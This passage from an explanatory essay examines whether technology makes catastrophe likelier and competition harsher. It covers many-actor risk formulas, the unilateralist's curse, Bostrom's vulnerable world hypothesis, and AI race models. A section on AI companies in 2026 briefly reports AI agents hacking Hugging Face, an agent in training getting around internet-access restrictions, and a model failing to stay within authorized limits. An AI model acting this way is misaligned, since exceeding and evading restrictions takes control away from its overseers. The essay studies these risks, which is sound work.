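where N now counts the people who could act and not those who would suffer. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, and the formula gives the chance that they don't all refrain. If p is one in a million, a thousand capable people create an annual risk of 0.1%. With 100,000 people the risk is 9.5%, and with a million it is 63%. The average person is no more dangerous in the last case than in the first.

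John Sotos, a physician, extends this arithmetic over time in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). E is the number of actors who control a means of ending civilization, and P is each actor's annual chance of using it. Civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). Sotos finds the median lifetime by setting that probability to one half and solving for y. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so the median is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

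Sotos estimates that about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, now have the means to end civilization. For civilization to have a median lifetime of 1,000 years, each leader's chance of ending it could be no more than 0.035% a year. If a million people had the means, the median lifetime would be only 700 years even if each had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending civilization in a given year. Growth in the number of such people shortens it further, with 1% growth a year reducing a median of 600 years to about 190. Sotos also calculates that after 80 times the median lifetime, only one civilization in 10^24 would remain, and suggests that this could explain why astronomers see no other civilizations.

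These numbers depend on the chosen values of E and P, and nobody has measured P. The model also assumes that the first use always ends civilization, that E and P stay constant, and that actors decide independently. The last assumption makes a large difference because if the same crisis or ideology moves many people at once, their attempts cluster, and more years pass without any attempt than the formula implies. Sotos also leaves out the possibility that near misses could frighten people into taking better precautions.

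He says that letting P vary around its average would only shorten the expected survival time. That is true if some actors are more dangerous than others, but not if the uncertainty is about all of them together. Suppose E × P is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002 a year. If E × P were known to be 0.001, the average of the two, civilization would have a 13.5% chance of lasting 2,000 years. With the uncertainty, the chance is about 51%, because there is a 50% chance that this danger doesn't exist.

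### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also cause a disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who can each launch an initiative that affects everyone. All of them care only about the common good. Each estimates the initiative's value, with independent random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, one agent who mistakenly estimates it as positive is enough to cause harm, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The risk grows with the number of agents, because the highest estimate decides the outcome and tends to be further above the true value in larger groups.

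If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 97% with 20. In one of the paper's examples, 20 countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

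In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that a nuclear chain reaction could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and he resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

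The curse makes it less reassuring that selfish calculators would stop at very high levels of power. When k = 200, a calculator stops only if they realize that k is about 200. A calculator who thinks k is 90 expects to lose 0.9 and gain 1, and so goes ahead. The more calculators there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them makes that mistake.

Agents who understand the curse can do a good deal to avoid it. Each can ask what the initiative is probably worth given that all the others have declined to launch it. In one version of the model, agents do best by acting only when their estimate exceeds 0.54 if there are two of them, or 1 if there are four. Agents can also agree to abide by a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year agreed on guidelines. *Rational unilateralists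 aren't so cursed*, which has its own formal model of the problem, therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw of collective action that afflicts all kinds of agents.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the remedy, deferring to the group, might not have left the world better off if people had always followed it, since much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures. The historical record is also a poor guide to acts that nobody would survive. Many useful discoveries can outweigh many harmful ones, but they cannot outweigh one that ends humanity.

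### Harm that spreads and lasts

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Their descendants became a major pest and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues give this as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because many people could have imported rabbits and it took only one of them to cause the damage. It also shows that harm can keep growing long after the decision that caused it. Because rabbits breed, the eventual damage depended little on how many Austin released.

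Sotos worries most about technologies that copy themselves, because they could spread across the world at low cost and without heavy machinery. An attacker using bombs needs a way to deliver them and another bomb for each additional city, but something that replicates can multiply and spread with less work from the attacker.

When harm spreads over more people, a self-interested person also has less reason to avoid causing it. With k = 200 and 100 people sharing the harm, the doer loses 2 and has good reason to stop. If the same total harm falls on 1,000 people, the doer loses only 0.2 and carries on. Greenhouse gases work like this because the warming from one country's emissions affects all the others.

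Bostrom points out that people can't un-invent a technology. In the easy-nukes scenario, the survivors of a collapse would pass down the knowledge of how to build the bomb, and their descendants would face the danger again as soon as they could make glass and electric current. If that cycle repeated forever, humanity would never recover, and the disaster would be existential even though people survived it. Sotos notes that settling other planets would help, because one attack would not necessarily reach all of them.

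### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball would destroy the civilization that drew it, either invariably or by default. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes. They also can't reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people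 have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with unusual motives cause it | Easy nukes |
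| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | A great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real forecasts |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that people discover only by using it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

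The formula for many capable actors describes type 1, in which a rare motive is enough to cause disaster if many people have the means. Type 2b resembles the model with 100 people, in which each person gains from an act whose harm falls mostly on others. Disaster in this case requires only motives that everybody has, such as wanting money and convenience.

Type 2a involves more than scaling. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track. Whoever struck first could have destroyed the other side's weapons and survived, so each side would have feared waiting. Here technology changes the reward for using the bombs without making them more powerful, which is closer to the intensification claim.

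Whether a case is type 0 or type 2a depends on what people would do if they could coordinate. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition, and ten more years of study could have resolved the doubt. The scientists would presumably have preferred to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, so he counts this hypothetical case as type 2a. In a type 0 case, people would go ahead even with perfect coordination, because they would wrongly think the benefits were worth the risk.

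Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well below an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from either loss. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, but the milder version could be true even if the stricter one is false.

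In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the picture of an urn treats invention as essentially random. He argues that engineers develop technologies step by step from neighbouring ones, so researchers could map the possibilities, find the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. Bostrom considers giving up technological development in general unpromising. Ćirković compares this view to despairing of fixing a broken-down car because it has tens of thousands of parts, when a mechanic needs to know only what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail.

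The comparison is imperfect because mechanics learn which parts fail by seeing many cars break down, and nobody has that kind of experience with technologies that end civilizations. Nielsen's point about immunity and missile shields is a better reason to distrust the urn. If a technology's danger depends on what people have already invented, a ball that would be black if drawn early can be grey if drawn later.

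### Whether defence keeps up

Technology helps defenders as well as attackers. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more.

One of their models concerns flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found and fixed it. Take a program with 10 flaws, which both sides search for independently. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number that the attacker can use is

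A × (10 − D)/10

When each side finds 1 of the 10 flaws, the expected number that the attacker can use is 0.9. That number rises to 2.5 when each finds 5, then falls to 0.9 when each finds 9 and to zero when each finds all 10. Equal growth in investment thus helps the attacker at first, because each side finds flaws that the other has missed, and later helps the defender, who by then misses few. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an army leaves gaps in a front until it is large enough to fill them.

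They identify four conditions that together are sufficient for this pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a route can stop an attack along it. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every route. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, and achieves something significant if it succeeds on one.

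Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that a defender can cover every route, because large numbers of interceptors would get in one another's way. Even if defenders fire one interceptor at each missile, more missiles get through as the attack grows. If interceptors stop 90% of the missiles and the rest all strike their targets, an attack with 10 missiles leads to 1 strike, and an attack with 1,000 leads to 100.

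Automated tools for finding software flaws, including AI tools, increase the effort of both attackers and defenders. In the model, this increase helps attackers first and defenders later. But if the tools tend to find the same flaws whoever uses them, defenders benefit sooner, because they can fix the flaws that attackers would have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect unclear. In the long run, they think defenders would win if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

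Their paper leaves attacks with pathogens to future work, and its result for software doesn't necessarily apply to them. A vendor can fix a flaw before anyone attacks, but a defence against a new disease may have to wait until someone identifies the disease. After that, Sotos writes, people must develop, test, manufacture, distribute and use a remedy before the harm takes hold. He adds that a defence against one attack may be useless against the next. If a million attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilization would remain exposed for a million years. Even if people eventually find a defence against every attack, they still have to survive until each defence is ready.

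However, an advantage for the attacker does not always make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states fare best when defense has a strong advantage, second best when offense does, and worst when the balance is intermediate. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. In the intermediate case, states need large arsenals to keep the peace, and any war that happens is large. This result is reassuring about some conflicts between states, but it offers little reassurance about a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, because such a group would not want a small, quick war.

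### How many people want a catastrophe

The risk from many capable actors also depends heavily on p, the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year. With a million capable people, the annual risk is 63% if p is one in a million and 0.1% if p is one in a billion, and no survey could measure p precisely enough to distinguish between those two values.

Bostrom argues that some fraction of people would choose almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or even curiosity. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. These groups show that this "apocalyptic residual" exists, but they are weak evidence of its size. They are even weaker evidence of p, its share among people with the skill to carry out such an attack. Skilled people may be less inclined to mass murder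 than the general population, perhaps because long training selects for patience and gives them more to lose. If so, technology that reduces the need for skill would raise p as well as N.

In Sotos's model, P is the probability that an actor triggers the disaster for any reason, including folly, incompetence and equipment that doesn't fail safely. Those causes don't require intent, so P would not be zero even if nobody wanted a catastrophe.

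Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. People join it because of their experiences, so societies can shrink it. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of it and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites an alien civilization to invade Earth. Ćirković therefore recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing their followers. He warns that expanding surveillance and policing, even with good intentions, could radicalize more people.

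He relies heavily on fiction to show how such radicalization happens and gives no estimate of how many people it affects. But his main point doesn't depend on that number. When the annual risk is small, it is roughly N × p, so cutting p to a tenth cancels a tenfold rise in the number of capable people. If technology raised that number from a thousand to a million, p would have to fall to a thousandth of what it was to keep the risk the same.

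## How technology makes competition harsher

Supporters of the intensification claim have to show that, as technology improves, people lose more by holding back. Evidence for the scaling claim doesn't show this.

### Four restraints on competition

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, names four restraints that have kept competition from forcing people to give up everything that doesn't help them win: spare resources, physical limits, competition that happens to serve people, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that the fourth will be enough.

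To illustrate spare resources, Alexander imagines rats that reach an empty island full of food and spend their leisure making art. Once the island is crowded, rats that give up art to forage survive slightly more often, and after enough generations no rat makes art. The Industrial Revolution instead gave humans more spare resources, because output grew faster than population. In a reply to Alexander, the blog Nintil notes that birth rates in rich countries have since fallen below two children per couple. For two centuries, then, technology has mostly strengthened this restraint on competition. Alexander worries about beings that can copy themselves, such as software minds, which could multiply until they used up any surplus. Nintil answers that laws could constrain such beings as they constrain people now.

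Alexander's example of a physical limit is that a slave owner who starved his slaves would get less work out of them. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, removed a different limit. Removing seeds from short-fibred cotton by hand had been so slow that the crop was barely profitable. The gin made it very profitable, and the enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. As the intensification claim predicts, a planter who refused to own slaves now gave up far more income than before. Alexander, citing the historian John Moes, suggests that Southern slavery was nevertheless inefficient and that officials had blocked more profitable arrangements in which slaves kept part of their earnings. Nintil replies that most economic historians now side with Robert Fogel, who found Southern slavery efficient. If Fogel was right, physical limits restrained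 slave owners less than Alexander supposes.

Competition serves people when a seller has to please them to win. A coffee grower who lets quality fall too far will lose customers, but Alexander notes that a pesticide that raised yields and secretly made customers sick would let a grower win while harming them. Victorian grocers did much the same when they adulterated food with the help of chemistry. In the 1850s the physician Arthur Hill Hassall used a microscope to help detect the adulteration, *The Lancet* published the sellers' names, and Parliament passed a general law against the practice in 1860. But Hassall's readers, like airline passengers, were protecting themselves, and coffee drinkers may not switch brands to save a rare bird's habitat.

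Coordination is the restraint that technology has most obviously helped. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their missiles partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Alexander accepts that technology can improve coordination, but he fears untraceable markets that no government could police, and a superintelligent AI with more power than everyone else combined.

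These cases don't show a steady trend towards harsher competition. The cotton gin increased what competitors lost by holding back, while the microscope and the satellite reduced it. The claim that technology makes competition harsher is more plausible for particular technologies than for technology as a whole, and most plausible where arriving second is much worse than arriving first.

### Rönn's arms races

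Rönn describes an arms race for resources and another for power, and sees a third under way for intelligence. In the race for resources, technology has cut the time it takes to fell a tree from days with a stone axe to seconds with a modern harvester. Societies that exploit nature ruthlessly grow stronger and displace those that don't. In the race for power, weapons have advanced from an axe that could kill one person in a minute to bombs that could kill billions. In the race for intelligence, the United States and China are competing to build superintelligent AI. Rönn considers this race different in kind because human intelligence has so far limited how lethal weapons can be, and AI might remove that limit.

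The axes, harvesters and bombs support the scaling claim by showing how much more one person can destroy, but they don't show whether the pressure to do so has grown. To argue that it has, Rönn also claims that a state can't simply opt out of these races. Nintil thinks this is too strong. Some countries have no army, and Canada and Mexico don't expect an American invasion even though they couldn't stop one. Global stockpiles of nuclear weapons have also fallen since the Cold War.

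Rönn's main example of a race that nobody could leave is the Manhattan Project. The scientists at Los Alamos believed they were racing Germany. The new technology had made falling behind much more dangerous, because a country that lost the race for an atomic bomb might have lost the war within weeks, whereas one that fell behind on an ordinary weapon might have fought for a year with worse tanks. Even a small chance of a German bomb therefore seemed to justify an enormous effort.

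Germany had largely left the race for an atomic bomb by 1942, when its army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up on a large programme. The Allies confirmed this only in late 1944, from papers they captured in Strasbourg. Until then, nobody at Los Alamos could have known that it was safe to slow down. Rotblat then left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May.

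Fear of Germany can explain why the Manhattan Project began, but not why it continued once Germany was no longer a rival. The war against Japan was one reason, and the Soviet Union was another. Rotblat later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had remarked in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. The case supports the claim that technology makes competition harsher, since the stakes changed what cautious people thought was acceptable. But this happened because people made calculations from bad information, not through selection.

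### How rivals trade safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formally modeled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. If the winner's safety level is s, disaster follows with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

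Suppose e = 1 and everyone can see that one team leads the next by 0.3 in skill. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can choose just under 0.2 and win, which gives it nearly a 20% chance of a good outcome when it would otherwise have none. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could win only by abandoning safety altogether, and that would guarantee a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrower lead means a more dangerous AI.

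The table gives the chance of disaster in equilibrium when e = 1. The number μ measures how much skill counts against corner-cutting.

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 5, two teams | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| μ = 5, five teams | 0% | 17% | 39% |

Adding three more teams usually raises the risk, because the best two are then likely to be closer in skill. Information about skill can also raise the risk. A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill, including its own, hesitates to give up safety for an advantage it may not need, but when everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead.

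Adding a team sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own skill, μ = 1 and teams hardly mind losing (e = 0.1), a third team lowers the risk from 39.4% to 37.5%. The most skilled of three teams tends to be better than the most skilled of two, so it can be more cautious and still win.

Technology enters the model through μ, which reflects how much talent matters relative to skipping tests. A field is fairly safe when talent decides the winner and dangerous when any competent team can win by skipping tests. The model doesn't imply that fields become more dangerous in this way as they advance. It also assumes a single race, so teams have no chance to punish a rival that cheated in an earlier one.

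### When unsafe development spreads

The teams in that model calculate what to do, whereas those in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) copy whoever is doing well, the same process as in the replicator equation. Two teams at a time race through W rounds of development towards a prize B, and each round also brings a smaller benefit b. Being safe reduces a team's payoff by c in every round. Unsafe teams avoid this reduction and move s times as fast, but they lose everything with probability p. A third type of team starts out safe and then does whatever its rival did in the previous round.

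When the prize is close and much larger than the benefits along the way, only B, s and p matter much. Count the prize so that two safe teams earn 1 each. A safe team that meets an unsafe one loses the race and earns 0. The unsafe team earns 2s(1 − p), the whole prize at a faster rate, if it survives. Two unsafe teams share the prize and earn s(1 − p) each. Everyone is therefore better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 > s(1 − p), or

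p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation favours safety only if safe teams do better on average in a population that is half safe and half unsafe. That requires 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

For a speed advantage of 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams settle on safety by themselves. Below 0.33, teams as a group do better by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where all teams would prefer safety but unsafe development spreads anyway.

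A faster technology can make unsafe development prevail even when the risk stays the same. If the risk is 0.8 and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, safety prevails. If a new technique makes unsafe development twice as fast, the second threshold rises to 0.83 and unsafe development takes over, although everyone would still be better off safe. A team that calculated its payoffs would have no reason to go unsafe while surrounded by safe teams, since it would earn 0.8 instead of 1. But once enough teams have gone unsafe through error or experiment, the rest do better by copying them.

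More competitors enlarge the dilemma zone, because an unsafe team is then more likely to win. But safe teams dominate if the prize is so far off that the benefits of each round matter more. This fits the German army's loss of interest in 1942. In such a long race, the model can even imply that regulators should encourage risk-taking. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that punishing all unsafe development would suppress useful innovation where the risk is low.

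Those recommendations depend on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues find similar results when a disaster also hurts the other racers, but they do not count the welfare of people outside the race. Counting it would shrink the zone in which unsafe development is better for everyone, and for a risk of human extinction the zone would nearly vanish.

A laboratory test of a similar race gave mixed results. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also brought a higher immediate payoff, but they added to the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results supported neither of two predictions made in advance: that people would play more safely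 at 90% than at 60%, and that cautious people would make fewer unsafe moves.

Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the previous round, which raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8 in the fullest analysis. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players were safer when ahead and less safe when behind in both full versions of the analysis, but the result was statistically significant in only one, and barely (p = 0.048). The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The experiment is evidence that people respond to recklessness with recklessness, but it leaves open whether stiffer competition produces more of it, because every group faced the same competition.

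### What a head start is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyzes three competing AI companies using a number, κ, that corresponds closely to the strength of competition. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share brings it sooner to AI that surpasses human experts, but leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. If there is none, one company wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

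A company slows down by a month only if the delay reduces the danger enough. If the companies acted as one, the required reduction would equal r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. For N companies that race, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The first term is larger than r because each company counts only its own Nth of the danger it adds. The other is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With r at 0.25% and π at one half, three racing companies demand a reduction of 8.3% for each month of delay, and 7.5 points of that come from the contest. A cartel would accept 0.25%.

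| Three companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Baseline race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A company that adopts the slow pace alone achieves 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Requiring more safety research is partly self-defeating, because companies would respond by racing harder. If every company had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall to 54%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which covers audits but not speed.

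These figures describe a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that the companies would spend the 50% he had assumed, so the model can't establish that the contest is as decisive as κ implies. The share of the danger he attributes to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes 39%. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25%, those shares fall to 69% and 20%.

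To show that technology makes competition harsher, we would still need to show that it raises κ. It might do so in AI, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors, so an early lead could compound. Technology might also lower κ. Gan shows that if every company published its findings at once, no one could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, telling rivals how capable you are makes the race more dangerous, but in Gan's model, giving them the capability itself removes the reason to race. In practice, though, companies publish late and incompletely, and publication would also give the results to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

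### AI companies in 2026

Competition appears to limit how much restraint AI companies can show. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the leader's rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leading team can take only as much care over safety as its lead permits.

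OpenAI then paused training more than once. It suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped further training of its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

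A company forced to race could not have paused. Still, OpenAI stopped after its own failures had embarrassed it and drawn in investigators. In Han and colleagues' terms, p had risen for OpenAI itself. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that fell mainly on outsiders and had not yet caused an incident.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a general slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, according to *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026). These choices fit Gan's model, in which a company gives up little by admitting evaluators but much more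 by slowing down before its rivals do. Anthropic released a new flagship model ten days after the essay, and Google announced one on 30 September. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons (ETV Bharat, in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

So competition has made these companies unwilling to promise open-ended restraint, but it hasn't prevented them from stopping for weeks at a time. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI will lose customers to rivals that kept going, as selection would require. One year of evidence is also not enough to show that better technology has made the pressure stronger. It would help to know whether a month's delay hurts an AI company more now than it did in 2020.

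### Wealth, drift and altruism

One objection to the claim that technology intensifies competition is that it also makes people richer, and richer people are under less pressure to abandon their scruples. A skipper with savings, for example, can sit out a bad season. This is Alexander's own first restraint, and it seems right for competition over survival.

Wealth eases competition much less when people compete for rank. Alexander describes families who took on a second income to buy houses in good school districts. Because the number of such houses hardly changed, the extra money mostly raised house prices, and families with one income fell behind. The prize in Gan's model works the same way. If everything in the industry doubled in value, including the prize, the companies would race exactly as hard, because their choices depend only on the prize's share of the total.

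The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry from Rönn's. In his writing on what he calls cultural drift, he argues that selection on whole cultures has become too weak. Peace and wealth now keep a culture going whatever its norms, and many small cultures have merged into a few large ones, which leaves less variety to select from. Norms meanwhile change quickly, so harmful ones can build up unchecked. His leading example is low fertility.

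Alexander gives an example of how weak this selection can be. Members of the Quiverfull movement, American Christians who try to have as many children as possible, calculated that if each of their couples had eight children and other couples had two, they could grow from 2% of the population to about half in three generations. But they conceded that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, an average of only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would stay, and the movement would shrink. Hanson expects groups that keep their children, such as the Amish, to do better.

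His argument is consistent with the race models, because selection can be strong among companies even when it is weak among the cultures they belong to. But if he is right, Rönn can't rely on competition between societies to eliminate the ones that let their companies race.

Nintil's main objection is that Alexander assumes perfectly selfish people. He suggests that making them 95% selfish would be enough to change the outcome. Alexander's own example of a thousand fish farms sharing a lake can test this. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. Every farm earns nothing if nobody buys a filter and $700 a month if everyone does. But a selfish owner won't buy one, because it saves that owner only $1 a month.

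If owners value a dollar that goes to someone else at 5 cents, a filter that saves the other 999 farms a total of $999 is worth about $51 to its buyer, still far below $300. Owners would buy filters only if they valued others' dollars at about 30 cents or more. A little altruism doesn't help much in *Racing to the Precipice* either. With two teams, μ = 1 and public skill levels, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.95 reduces the risk of disaster from 67% to 65%.

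Technology can change this result in either direction. If more intensive farming made each farm's waste ten times as harmful, the same 5% altruists would value a filter at about $510 and buy it. Scaling up the harm can therefore strengthen restraint among people who care a little about one another. But if the filter's price then rose to $600, the altruists would stop buying it.

Nintil's argument is stronger when people deal with each other repeatedly. They can then reward cooperation and shun cheats, and he argues that most real dilemmas are of this kind. Companies can also end a race by merging. In early 2000, PayPal and X.com were competing so hard that many PayPal employees worked 100-hour weeks. The two companies then merged because they feared a crash in technology shares. Competitors racing towards a single decisive prize have fewer chances to retaliate, but they could still merge.

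Altruists must also stay in business. When a neighbour stops using a filter, an owner who keeps one earns $699 a month and the neighbour earns $999. The owner can afford to keep filtering if loan payments are $500 a month, but not if they are $800 because the owner borrowed more to keep up with the latest equipment.

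## Why law and regulation fall behind technology

A fish farmer with $800 a month in loan payments can keep the filter only if a rule requires every farmer to keep theirs. Such rules often arrive late, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he describes it as technology outpacing "the speed of governance and regulation".

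Even a constant delay can leave more and more harm unchecked. Suppose the fleet in the bay can catch twice as much every ten years, and the village always takes twenty years to adapt its rules. When the fleet can catch 100 tonnes a year, the rules suit a fleet that could catch 25, so nobody has planned for the other 75. Ten years later, the fleet can catch 200 tonnes a year, the rules suit a fleet that could catch 50, and nobody has planned for the other 150. In general, if the delay is T years and capacity doubles every d years, capacity is 2^(T/d) times what the rules suit, or 4 times in this example. That ratio stays the same as long as T and d do, but the unplanned tonnage keeps growing.

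### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

*Sociology and Scientism* recounts that the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922). He thought that inventions accumulate roughly exponentially, because each new one can combine with earlier ones, and that institutions then have to adjust. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes the lag as the period of disequilibrium before institutions adjust.

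One of Ogburn's examples was compensation for factory accidents. Germany had a scheme by 1884, but most American states had none until the 1910s. The states could have copied the German plan, so a shortage of ideas doesn't explain the delay. Ogburn pointed out that only the workers needed the law, while society as a whole had to pass it. He added that such reforms often cost richer people money and bring them no special benefit. An externality can therefore delay the law as well as cause the harm, because the people who escape the harm have little reason to vote for a change. Ogburn also noted that most state legislatures met only every two years, which was a further obstacle.

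He admitted that a lag is hard to measure. Someone has to decide when the old arrangement stopped being good enough. A proposal for reform doesn't prove that a lag exists, since the reform may be a bad one. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective, and argues that the concept let social scientists look impartial while they took sides.

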